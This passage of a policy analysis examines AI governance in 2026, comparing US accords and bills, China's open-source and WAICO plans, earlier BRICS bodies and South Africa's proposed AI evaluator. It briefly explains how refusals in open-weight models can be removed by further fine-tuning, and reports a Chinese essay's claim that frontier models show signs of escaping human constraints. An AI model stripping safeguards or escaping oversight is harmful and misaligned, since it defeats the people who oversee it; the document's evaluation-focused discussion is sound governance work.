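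Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, described Amodei and Altman as heading to the UN to request the oversight that Trump had just rejected. Their companies' support would be of limited help to a BRICS evaluator, because an American company can want international rules in principle and still obey its own government when the two conflict.

Trump objected to foreign control, but he soon accepted some checks at home. On 29 September he and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 2026. Minimum standards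 for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

The accord makes outside audits normal for the largest American developers, as Ramaphosa wanted. But each company hires its own auditor, so the audits are not independent in the sense he probably meant. The accord has no legal penalty, so a company that misses the deadline risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. A BRICS body would benefit only if the companies published the audits or agreed to share them.

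### The bills in Congress

The US Congress could make such promises legally binding. By 4 December its members had put forward three major proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None has passed.

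Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model, as drug companies must for new drugs. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

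These bills could help or hurt a BRICS mechanism. An American regulator would produce evaluations and incident files that do not exist today, and some might become public. But developers would also have a better excuse for turning other evaluators away, because a government with full access would already have examined their models. The US government would decide whether to share the files. Arnold and Llerena favour sharing, but they have in mind the United States and its close allies, which excludes most of BRICS.

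The US government might also forbid deeper access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in 2026 to keep their technology away from American adversaries. It is therefore unlikely to let the same companies send unreleased models to a laboratory that China and Russia help run. Amodei's legislative proposals wouldn't change this, since he wants outside evaluators to work mainly under American law.

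### Market access as leverage

The EU shows how a government can get information from American developers without Washington's consent. The July attack began in OpenAI's research network and hit another technology company, but OpenAI still reported it to Brussels because European law applies to developers that sell their models in Europe. BRICS countries could likewise require any developer that sells AI services in the country to report serious incidents involving its models, wherever they happen.

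The strength of such a demand depends on what the company would lose by leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran, so those three countries cannot threaten to withdraw market access. The leverage comes from the other eight members, especially India, which Altman has called OpenAI's second-largest market. India, Brazil and Indonesia together have about 1.9 billion people, and a company that hopes to serve the whole world would not give them up to avoid paperwork.

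A developer might give up much more to avoid handing over a model's weights than to avoid a reporting duty. Reporting adds little work once a company has written the same report for the AI Office, and a BRICS rule could require a copy. Giving access to unreleased models would expose trade secrets and might violate American restrictions. Developers could respond by delaying new products in BRICS countries, which would harm hospitals and small businesses there, among others. Users could switch to Chinese open-weight models, which would weaken developers' threat to leave but also put more AI outside any reporting rule.

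The United States could also retaliate. During the Rio summit in July 2025, Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on any country that aligned with what he called the anti-American policies of BRICS. If India passed its own reporting law, with the same duties for Chinese and American companies, it would be harder to retaliate against than a law with BRICS in the title. Each member could then pass its reports to the evaluator without a treaty, though governments could still withhold anything that embarrassed them.

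Some members might get the EU's information directly. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, as Arnold and Llerena explain. The EU would probably consider this for Brazil, India or South Africa. It is much less likely to agree if the information would then go to a body on which Russia has a seat.

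## China's rival plan for AI cooperation

On 13 September 2026, the day Ramaphosa spoke, China's president, Xi Jinping, offered to build BRICS cooperation on AI around open models, which anyone can download. Several of the best Chinese models are open, whereas BRICS countries would have to bargain for access to the best American ones. Xi also invited BRICS countries to join an international AI organisation that China had founded two months earlier and that South Africa had already joined.

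### What Xi offered

The first of five initiatives Xi announced in New Delhi was on AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls on BRICS to unite Global South, deepen cooperation* (2026), China would take the lead in setting up a BRICS open-source AI community, support joint work on developing and using large language models, and hold seminars and training courses. The other four initiatives covered trade, digital industry, smart factories and engineer training. Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026) noted that Xi had proposed a separate BRICS initiative on using AI in industry a day earlier.

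An open-source community is usually an online group of programmers who share code, data and models, and fix each other's mistakes. Xinhua gave no budget or starting date for this one. "Joint work" on language models could mean training a new model together, which would be very expensive, or adapting a Chinese model to Amharic or Zulu, which a university team could do.

China's earlier projects suggest that its plan would be modest in scale. Xi announced a China-BRICS AI centre in 2024. It has since held 55 events to match AI companies with customers and trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries, according to China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026). That averages fewer than two officials per country. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries another 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. If these were divided evenly among the 134 countries in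 the UN bloc of developing countries, each would get seven or eight places a year, enough to help a ministry but not to staff a testing laboratory.

The invitation to join China's new organisation appears in *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's digest of a Japan Times article, but not in Xinhua's report.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

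China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that will promote cooperation on AI and its governance. "Independent" refers to its legal status and does not mean that it is free from its members' influence.

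Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 37 signatories. News reports in September still put the membership at nearly 30.

Seven of the eleven BRICS members are among the signatories. Vajiram & Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), an Indian guide for civil service candidates, lists China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia as founders, and Iran signed on 31 July. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not listed as founders or later signatories. Six of the ten BRICS partner countries have also signed: Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

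WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a regional communications body that includes six of the founders. These functions do not include testing models or collecting incident reports. According to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an article on the agreement's text in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, each member appears to have a vote in WAICO's council, which tries to reach consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. The agreement covers only civilian uses of AI.

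If that account of the voting rules is right, China has no formal veto in the organisation it founded, although it has one in BRICS. If all 37 members voted, 25 votes would carry a decision and 13 could block it. China would still have considerable informal influence as the host and the member with by far the strongest AI industry.

South Africa supports WAICO. Its science minister, Blade Nzimande, signed the agreement on 16 July. A few days later he told his Chinese counterpart that South Africa would help get the organisation running, according to SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026). His delegation included officials from the Presidency, as the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande undertakes an official visit* (2026) shows, so Ramaphosa's office presumably knew what the country had joined. No South African statement on the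 BRICS open-source community has been found. Patel's headline that Ramaphosa backed China's plan overstates what Ramaphosa said in New Delhi, but it is close to his government's policy on WAICO.

Ramaphosa did not explain why BRICS needed a new mechanism so soon after South Africa helped found WAICO. Two possible reasons are that WAICO has no testing role and that India is not a member.

### China's case

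Xi argued for the plan most fully at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. His speech is reprinted in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). He said countries should encourage open source and help poorer countries build their own capacity, to avoid "creating new historical injustice in AI". He also objected to countries that overstretch national security in AI and put their own security above everyone else's. US export controls on advanced chips were an obvious target, though he did not name the United States.

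Two months later, Chinese officials presented open-source AI as an alternative to closed American models. According to the BRICS platform's digest, they criticised governments that disrupt AI supply chains with blacklists and technology restrictions.

In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay under the name Qing Yuan. It cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the UN panel's count for 2025, in which Chinese institutions produced 35 of 107 notable models. Even if developed countries had made all the rest, their share would be only 67%. The World Bank must have used an earlier period or counted differently. The gap between China and most of BRICS is now as striking as the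 gap between rich and poor countries.

The argument for access is still a good one. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it if the supplier goes bankrupt or a foreign government imposes sanctions, whereas paid access to a closed model over the internet can end overnight. Open models don't remove dependence entirely, because the next version, the chips and much of the expertise still come from abroad. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, has heard this worry from officials in developing countries. He told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that some African governments that are still building electricity and internet networks feel pushed into an AI race they can't afford and fear a new kind of technological dependence.

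Some Chinese experts go further and put access before rules. Jiang Qingquan, an economist at Xiamen University of Technology, told China Daily that the international community must work out how all countries can access and use AI "before discussing its regulation". Ramaphosa wanted investment and safety measures at the same time. The order matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that was released before the rules were made.

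Xi, by contrast, said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems. The chair's statement from the conference was more specific. It said that leading AI companies should develop models "with prudence" and build in guardrails, and that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, with a record of what they do. The statement also backed the UN's scientific panel, but it left the guardrails to the companies and did not assign an outside body to test them.

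### India's doubts and others'

India has the most reason among BRICS members to be wary of Chinese leadership, and it is the only one of the five older members outside WAICO. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggested that security concerns and India's other alignments might explain its absence, and warned that by staying out, India risked losing influence over rules its BRICS partners were helping to write. At its AI Impact Summit in February, the Indian government offered a path between Washington and Beijing, which Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) called a "third way".

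Experts quoted in *Xi Pitches Tech-Driven BRICS Agenda, Experts Question China's Larger Vision* (Mathew, 2026) wanted closer scrutiny of Xi's initiatives and a clearer collective vision for the enlarged group. In *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), analysts in China said that China and India have common interests in open-source technology and digital infrastructure but need more political trust to act on them.

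Developing Telecoms' *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO* pointed out that no major American ally was among the founders, and that the world could end up with two sets of AI standards and infrastructure. It also predicted that China would use the organisation to influence international rules, despite its assurances that it would not lead. That seems likely, though the United States and Britain do the same through the Western-led testing network they belong to. Kenya belongs to that network and is a founding member of WAICO, so South Africa could belong to both as well.

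The leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration the day before Xi presented the open-source plan. According to the BRICS platform's digest, the declaration called for cooperation to make AI accessible, inclusive, safe, secure and reliable. It did not explicitly endorse Xi's ideas on AI, but either he or Ramaphosa could claim its wording as support.

### Sharing AI and checking it

The two proposals deal with different problems, and China's is much further along.

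| | South Africa's proposal | China's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Find out what AI systems can do and how they behave | Give more countries access to models, training and standard-setting |
| What existed by September 2026 | A proposal in a speech | Downloadable models, a training centre and WAICO |
| Who would lead | Undecided | China |
| First benefit to a poorer member | Better evidence about the systems it uses | Cheaper technology and trained people |
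| Who would check safety | An independent scientific mechanism | Mainly developers and national governments |

Governments will probably find China's plan easier to support than South Africa's. A minister can show voters the results of a training course, but a successful safety test may produce only a report that a popular product has a fault. China's plan also requires little of Chinese companies, most of which release open models by choice. The chair's statement in Shanghai promised to respect companies' "independent choices" on open source, so China was not offering to force developers to publish their weights.

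The plans could still support each other. An open-source community would spread models faster, so more people would need to know how safe those models are. It would also give evaluators shared tools and a place to publish tests in languages that American developers neglect. In July BRICS members signed an agreement in Bengaluru to cooperate on standards, which China Daily called the group's first joint move into setting international AI standards. They could use it to agree on test methods without creating a new organisation.

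Standards could also become the main point of conflict between WAICO and a BRICS evaluator, which would have seven member governments in common. If WAICO wrote a standard for a "safe" model and the evaluator used stricter tests, a Chinese developer could meet the standard but fail the tests.

### Testing without permission

Open weights solve the evaluator's most difficult problem, getting access to the model. Zhou Li wrote in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) that three of China's strongest models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, have public weights that companies, universities and research institutes can run on their own servers if they follow the licence. A BRICS team testing these models would not have to sign a confidentiality agreement or show the developer its results before publication.

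It would need suitable computers, though. All three models use only a small part of their parameters for each piece of text they process, which keeps running costs down, but the computer has to hold all of them in memory. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes. A widely used type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, which gives these minimum requirements:

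| Model | Total parameters | Used for each piece of text | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 40 billion | 10 |

These figures do not include the working memory needed for long tasks, although a more compact format could halve them. A good university computing centre could run GLM-5.3. Running thousands of long hacking trials on Kimi K3 would take much more hardware or time.

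According to Zhou's article, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of the CyberGym hacking test, the highest score in the world, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute judged an earlier version, GLM-5.2, to be four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Both could be right, since the newer version may be much better and one test doesn't cover every hacking skill. A BRICS evaluator could check the claim by testing GLM-5.3 on new tasks. If the claim is true, anyone can download a model that is among the best at finding weaknesses in software.

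That possibility is also the main objection to open weights. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken or remove the refusals by training it a little more on examples in which it complies. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Filters that block requests before they reach the model usually run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the model can run it without them.

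An evaluator should therefore judge an open model by how it behaves after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. A BRICS team would have an advantage over outside testers of a closed model, because it could try to remove the safeguards itself without anyone's permission.

But it could do this only after the weights were public, too late to affect the decision to release them. Banks and power companies could still use a warning to strengthen their defences, and the developer could be more careful with its next model.

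A delay between a model's launch as an online service and the release of its weights would help evaluators. British and American testers used such a gap to report on Kimi K3, and the members of a BRICS open-source community could require one. A developer would give evaluators the weights, say, thirty days before everyone else, and the evaluators would publish their results before the general release. The developer would lose a month in a fast-moving market, and Chinese companies would object if American rivals did not face the same delay. Limiting the rule to models above a set level of hacking or biological ability would affect far fewer companies.

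Open-weight models also come from outside China. Zhou noted that Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight version of its strongest model, on 10 August. A BRICS evaluator that tested it alongside the Chinese models would seem less partial to either side. The evaluator still could not test the best closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may be more capable.

### China's warnings about losing control

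Chinese officials have warned about some of the same dangers as Ramaphosa. In July Xi said governments should constantly refine measures "to forestall loss of control". In September China published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, which lists loss of control and malicious use among the risks, Miailhe said.

The Qiushi essay of 16 November was much blunter. Its author wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay does not call for a slowdown. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*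 (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post cautioned that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

Its more practical complaints are more useful to South Africa, whose diplomats could quote them to Chinese officials almost unchanged. The author wrote that in 2026 criminals used AI in attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities, and that flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries. Governments lost time in responding because their rules differed on what to report, when to act and what to disclose. This supports the case for common incident reporting, one of Ramaphosa's four supports. The author also regretted that distrust between major powers was holding up joint risk assessment, and that countries do not recognise each other's standards for auditing algorithms.

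Other parts of the essay would help an opponent of the South African proposal. The author complained that AI governance is already fragmented among the UN, regional groups, summits and industry alliances, and a Chinese official could cite that as a reason not to create another BRICS body. WAICO also adds to the fragmentation, but the author praised it.

China may also become less open with its strongest models. The BRICS platform's digest reports official commentary saying that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of AI models. The evidence is thin, since the digest gives only a one-line summary, and no such rule has been found. Such a rule might keep dangerous abilities out of criminals' hands. It would also end open access to the models that most need testing, so a BRICS evaluator would have to ask Moonshot or DeepSeek for access, just as it would have to ask Anthropic.

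China may prefer to discuss these dangers with Washington. Trump said on 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting was short and added little, according to jacquesthibs. Miailhe wants the two countries to start with monitoring and responding to incidents, then bring in others. If they did, South Africa might be asked to join an arrangement the two largest AI powers had already designed. But an agreement between them would make it harder for China to tell BRICS that foreign scrutiny of its models was unacceptable.

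### China as host in 2027

As BRICS chair in 2027, China can set up a working group on Ramaphosa's proposal or leave it off the agenda. Little is publicly known about China's plans. According to the BRICS platform's digest, Chinese state media suggest that China will concentrate on AI, the digital economy and green development. The digest also says Beijing is likely to return to AI governance at the summit. The only related event Xi announced in New Delhi was a BRICS forum on trade in services.

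AI is therefore very likely to be on the agenda, but probably in the form of Xi's open-source community. South Africa could ask for the community to include evaluation. China would get a safety element for its main AI project, and South Africa would get testers, computers and a steady supply of models without needing agreement on a new institution. However, the evaluation would lose its independence, because the country leading the community would also be home to most of the companies being tested.

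China might instead suggest moving the work to WAICO, where South Africa is already a member and India could not block a decision. That would probably be quicker, but it would exclude India, the BRICS member best placed to check China's results, and leave no realistic chance that Americans would believe them. South Africa would do better to keep the evaluators in BRICS, let Indian and Brazilian teams lead the tests of Chinese models, and ask WAICO's members to use the published results.

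## How earlier BRICS scientific bodies fared

If the AI evaluators stayed in BRICS, they would belong to a group that has announced many joint scientific projects but seldom given them their own staff or budget. The group's clearest success is not a scientific body but the New Development Bank. In the speech that proposed the AI mechanism, Ramaphosa also named two of the scientific projects, a vaccine research centre and a network of telescopes. The vaccine centre mainly links national institutes, and astronomers were still applying for money for the telescopes in May 2026.

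| Body | Proposed | Agreed | Began work | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Development Bank | 2012 | 2014, by treaty | 2015; first loans in 2016 | A bank with its own capital and staff |
| Vaccine Research and Development Centre | 2018 | 2018 | 2022, online | Linked national centres |
| Intelligent Telescope and Data Network | 2017 | 2019 | Seed funding in 2021 | Seeking project money; a smaller pilot is under development |
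| AI study group | 2023 | 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Credit rating agency | By 2016 | No agreement known | – | No agency |

### The New Development Bank

India proposed the New Development Bank in 2012, the five BRICS leaders agreed to it in Durban in 2013, and they signed its treaty in Brazil in July 2014. It opened in Shanghai a year later and approved its first loans in April 2016. By the end of 2024 it had more than 200 staff and had approved about $39 billion for some 120 projects, mostly roads, railways, water systems and clean energy.

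The treaty settled the questions most likely to divide India and China. China got the headquarters, and an Indian banker, K. V. Kamath, became the bank's first president. Each founder subscribed $10 billion and got an equal vote, although China could have paid far more than the others and demanded more votes in return. Each share was $2 billion in cash and a promise to pay the other $8 billion if the bank gets into trouble.

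No founder of the New Development Bank has a veto. A simple majority decides ordinary matters, and the most important ones need support from four of the five founders and two-thirds of all votes. The founding governments insist on consensus at BRICS summits, but they accepted majority voting for a bank they fund. South Africa could cite this if other members said that an AI evaluator must work by consensus.

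The bank has also acted against a founder's interests. It stopped new business in Russia in March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The bank borrows from international investors, who might have charged more or stopped lending if it had continued. An AI evaluator would not face this pressure from investors, so its independence would depend more on its rules.

### The vaccine centre

In Johannesburg in 2018, BRICS leaders endorsed South Africa's proposal for a vaccine centre. By 2021 each of the five members had named a national centre to take part, according to a BRICS background note (2025). Ministers launched the joint centre by video on 22 March 2022, two years after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 a pandemic. At the launch, India's health minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, urged support for the WHO's target of vaccinating 70% of the world by mid-2022, according to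 *BRICS R&D Centre launch, March 22, 2022* (Consulate General of India, Vladivostok, 2022).

Mandaviya said the centre would do basic research, run preclinical and clinical studies, and help laboratories standardise their tests of candidate vaccines, according to Research Professional News' *Virtual initiative “important milestone” for cooperation, says South African minister*. Standardising tests is the closest of these jobs to AI evaluation. Laboratories that run the same test in the same way can compare results even if they are housed and funded separately.

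Three years after the launch, the centre's funding was still unsettled. BRICS's priorities for 2025 included bringing the New Development Bank into talks about financing the centre's projects. Another priority was an electronic exchange, proposed by Russia, for trading research services, equipment and technology. The background note gives no budget or staff numbers and mentions no vaccine that the centre has developed. The BRICS Think Tanks Council's *BRICS Vaccine Research and Development Centre* (2025) describes the centre's goals in similar terms and also reports no results.

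Evidence of joint work is hard to find, though the centre may have helped scientists in ways that these short documents leave out. ThePrint's *BRICS Vaccine Research Center launched in India* quotes India's health secretary on final-stage trials of a dengue vaccine, but the Indian Council of Medical Research was running those trials with its partner institutes. The health secretary also said that the centre was launched during India's presidency, but India's term had ended in December 2021 and China hosted the launch.

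Malaysia's news agency, Bernama, relayed the broadcaster TV BRICS's description of the centre as a "unified platform", but an expert in the same report said that members still had to turn their national capabilities into a shared platform. Commercial rivalry may be part of the reason. India's manufacturers supplied more than 150 countries, and China and Russia had Covid-19 vaccines of their own to sell, so none of the three had much reason to share its most valuable research with the others. AI developers in BRICS countries would be similarly reluctant to show an evaluator their unreleased models.

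### The telescope network

BRICS science ministers chose astronomy as one of five joint themes in 2014 and set up a working group the next year, according to *About BRICS Astronomy Consortium (BAC)* by IDIA, a South African research institute. The group decided in 2017 to have one flagship project and asked for ideas, and in 2019 it chose the telescope network. David Buckley of the South African Astronomical Observatory is the lead investigator. *The BRICS Intelligent Telescope and Data Network (BITDN)*, by Buckley, Barres de Almeida and colleagues, lists co-leaders at national institutes in Brazil, Russia, India and China.

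Under the plan, astronomers would first link existing telescopes so that when one detects a short-lived event, such as an exploding star, others can turn to it. They would later add about 70 new one-metre telescopes around the world, enough to cover the whole sky every few hours. The Hindu reported that delegates at a working group meeting recommended linking the existing telescopes. The project won seed funding in 2021.

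Five years later the organisers were still preparing a joint application to the BRICS science ministers' research programme. Chandra (2026), who coordinates the Indian part, invited colleagues in May to help write it. He told them that India would be "purely" a scientific partner in this call and had committed no money to it.

Brazil, China and South Africa have signed a memorandum for a pilot that will connect observatories in the three countries, according to TV BRICS's *BRICS countries create network of telescopes to study short-duration space phenomena*. They intend this smaller project as preparation for the full BRICS network. The pilot is linked to the Global Open Transient Telescope Array, a wider project that China's national observatories lead, Embassy News reported.

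The working group has kept meeting throughout. South Africa named a delegation of 17 to the group's twelfth annual meeting, in India in late October 2026, and the programme included a data science competition and the launch of a robotics and coding course, according to SAnews' *South Africa to boost BRICS astronomy cooperation* (2026). These meetings give astronomers contacts and training even if nobody builds the 70 telescopes. An AI evaluator stuck at the same stage would be much less useful, because the models would change several times while members discussed who should pay.

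### The AI study group and the rating agency

BRICS has already announced one joint body on AI. At the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, Xi said members had agreed to launch an AI study group soon. It was to be part of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, which had opened a Chinese branch in Shenzhen in 2019. Xi wanted the group to exchange information, help guard against AI's risks, and develop rules and standards that many countries could accept. He did not mention a budget or staff.

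It isn't clear what the group has done since. Jiang wrote in July 2026, almost three years later, that BRICS "lacks joint platforms and communication channels" for making itself heard on AI rules. That suggests the study group has had little influence, though it may have met without publicity. Other members could reasonably ask Ramaphosa why this group should not do the work of his proposed mechanism.

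The proposed BRICS rating agency is a closer parallel to an AI evaluator than the vaccine centre or the telescopes, because outsiders would have to believe its judgements. Three American-based companies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business of judging whether governments and companies will repay their debts. Many developing countries think the ratings are too harsh and raise their borrowing costs. India argued for a BRICS alternative, and in 2016 the bloc's leaders welcomed experts' work on whether to set one up. Chinese officials reportedly doubted that investors would trust it.

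That doubt was reasonable. Investors would have discounted a high rating for China or India from an agency those governments had founded. Even the New Development Bank uses ratings from S&P and Fitch to borrow more cheaply. A BRICS agency could have built a reputation by giving its founders bad ratings when they deserved them, but that would have taken years and annoyed the governments paying for it. An evaluation of an open-weight AI model is easier to check than a credit rating, because other testers can repeat it within weeks, whereas it may take decades to find out whether a rating was right.

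### What separates the bank from the rest

Lack of money explains part of the difference. The bank began with $10 billion in promised cash, while the scientific projects had to look for funding after they launched. But the five governments that found the $10 billion could also have paid for a vaccine laboratory if they had wanted one enough. The bank offered each founder loans for its own projects, whereas a country can often use the knowledge from a telescope or a safety test without having paid for it.

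The usual way of funding BRICS science makes this worse. A Brazilian government document authorising money for a joint BRICS research call describes support for projects that benefit from international collaboration. In such calls, each government normally pays its own researchers. Governments like this because no money leaves the country, but it provides no shared staff. It also lets a member take part in the science without contributing funds, as India planned to do in astronomy.

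A willing host helps but has not been enough for the telescope network, which has had a lead investigator in Cape Town, backed by an observatory there, since 2019. The vaccine centre had almost the opposite problem, because every member hosted part of it and no member was responsible for the whole.

A treaty doesn't guarantee that members will use a mechanism, either. The Contingent Reserve Arrangement, the members' emergency fund, has a treaty and $100 billion in pledges, but no member is known to have borrowed from it. Some useful cooperation needs only a modest agreement. In 2021, according to BRICS Brasil's *SPACE AGENCIES*, the five older members agreed to share data from satellites already in orbit, so they didn't have to build or launch any first.

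Relations between India and China seem to be only part of what decides how BRICS bodies fare. The two countries had to agree before the bank could open, and their reported disagreement probably hurt the rating agency. But the vaccine centre opened less than two years after their soldiers fought a deadly border battle, and the telescope network has moved slowly without any public quarrel between them.

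The most convincing explanation for the bank's success is that its founders committed money to a separate organisation with its own staff, and each expected to get something back. In the scientific projects, they mostly kept their money and people at home. Five cases can't prove this, especially with only one clear success. The bank differs from the other bodies in so many ways that almost any of its features could look like the cause.

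### How much BRICS delivers

Jim O'Neill, the economist who coined the acronym BRIC in 2001, has argued that it is hard to see what the group has done beyond creating the bank and holding annual meetings. Saha, Sharma and colleagues, writing for an Indian research institute in *India's BRICS Chairship 2026*, are much friendlier to BRICS, but they too call for tangible results beyond the bank and the reserve arrangement, and for the bank to lend more. They describe the admission of new members as BRICS's most consequential step in institution building so far, although a larger membership does not by itself produce vaccines or test results.

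Defenders of BRICS often cite its New Development Bank and Contingent Reserve Arrangement. An Indian diplomatic speech published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, presents the two as proof that BRICS can create "credible alternatives". Ramaphosa also cited the bank when he called for practical results, SAnews reported.

Oliver Stuenkel, an international relations scholar based in Brazil, argues that Western observers underrate the regular BRICS meetings of officials, scientists and regulators from countries that previously had little contact with one another. University of Toronto researchers who check a selection of BRICS summit promises have usually found that members keep more than 70% of them.

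These views conflict less than they appear to. Most of the promises examined in such studies concern what each government does at home or says in other organisations, so a country can keep them without contributing to a joint laboratory. The Toronto findings offer some hope for shared principles on human control or for national laws on reporting incidents, but little evidence on whether eleven governments would fund a team of testers for ten years without interfering in its work.

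### Which channel could carry an AI evaluator

The national science academies have come closest to suggesting a BRICS mechanism for evaluating AI. In a joint statement on AI and sustainable development, the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) proposed a possible BRICS AI Research and Innovation Network. Its tasks could include shared standards, ethical guidelines, joint pilot projects and "benchmarking of AI tools", which means testing different systems on the same tasks and comparing their scores.

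However, the academies were mostly thinking of useful applications, and their statement covers new materials, health care, climate, farming and disasters. They warned that AI in health care can be opaque, biased or badly suited to local patients, and they wanted testing facilities and multilingual models. A network built on these ideas might check whether software for reading chest X-rays works as well in Addis Ababa as in Shanghai. Testing whether a model helps someone attack a power grid would need different specialists and much tighter security.

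Thirteen academies endorsed the statement, eight from member countries and five from partners. None came from Iran, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Scientists could therefore begin without all eleven members, which would spare them some of the arguments that delay summit declarations. But academies are not always independent of governments. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, and Egypt's academy is part of the government's research administration. The academies also wrote that AI regulation must respect each country's circumstances, which a government could cite to keep its developers out of a common test.

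The science ministers' working groups can offer a regular route to research money, which the academies' statement did not. One of the groups already deals with information technology and high-performance computing. The ministers' research programme supports projects with teams from at least three member countries, so Indian, Brazilian and South African researchers could apply to test the same open-weight models without waiting for a summit decision. The telescope network shows the risk of relying on this route for anything permanent, because a project can spend years moving from one application to the next.

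The New Development Bank's treaty would be a better model for a permanent evaluator than any of the scientific projects. Members that wanted to join could pay equal shares in advance, hire staff who answer to the organisation, and give up the veto. A former US official thought a strong American testing centre would need $60 million a year. Ten years at that rate would cost $600 million, or 6% of the cash the five founders promised the bank.

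## South Africa between AI's risks and hopes of leapfrogging

If BRICS members split the cost of an evaluator equally, South Africa would pay about $5.5 million a year. A third of the country's labour force is unemployed. The government hopes that AI will improve schools and clinics, partly through leapfrogging, which means adopting a new technology without first adopting older ones. Ministers can fairly ask whether the money would do more good if they spent it on using AI instead of testing it.

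### From Rio to New York

President Cyril Ramaphosa treated AI mainly as a question of inequality in his speech to the July 2025 BRICS summit in Rio, *Intervention by President Cyril Ramaphosa on Multilateralism, Economic-Financial Affairs and Artificial Intelligence*. He said that today's choices would determine whether AI worsens global inequality or helps countries develop, and he agreed with Lula that it must serve everyone and "not just a few billionaires". He said AI was reshaping national security, among other areas, but did not mention hacking, biological weapons or loss of control.

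South Africa also held the presidency of the G20 that year and used it to set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. At their Johannesburg summit in November 2025, G20 leaders welcomed AI for Africa, a voluntary initiative to widen access to computing power, train people, collect data that represent Africans and build sovereign AI capacity on the continent. Building sovereign AI capacity was therefore South African policy well before New Delhi. But the United States boycotted the summit, took over the presidency and announced that it would not invite South Africa to the next one. The quarrel may be one reason Ramaphosa took his evaluation proposal to BRICS.

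In Rio he had worried about who would benefit from AI, but by September 2026, in New Delhi, he also worried about whether anyone could supervise it. Events abroad, such as the July attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slowdown, probably contributed more to this change than research in South Africa did.

The following week, South Africa's ambassador to the United Nations, Mxolisi Nkosi, said that technology companies themselves had called for "the slowing down of AI development" because of uncontrolled models and "rogue behaviour", according to Molobela (2026), in *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*. Ramaphosa had not mentioned a slowdown. Nkosi was reporting the companies' view, however, and he asked for a General Assembly statement committing countries to develop a global framework for governing AI.

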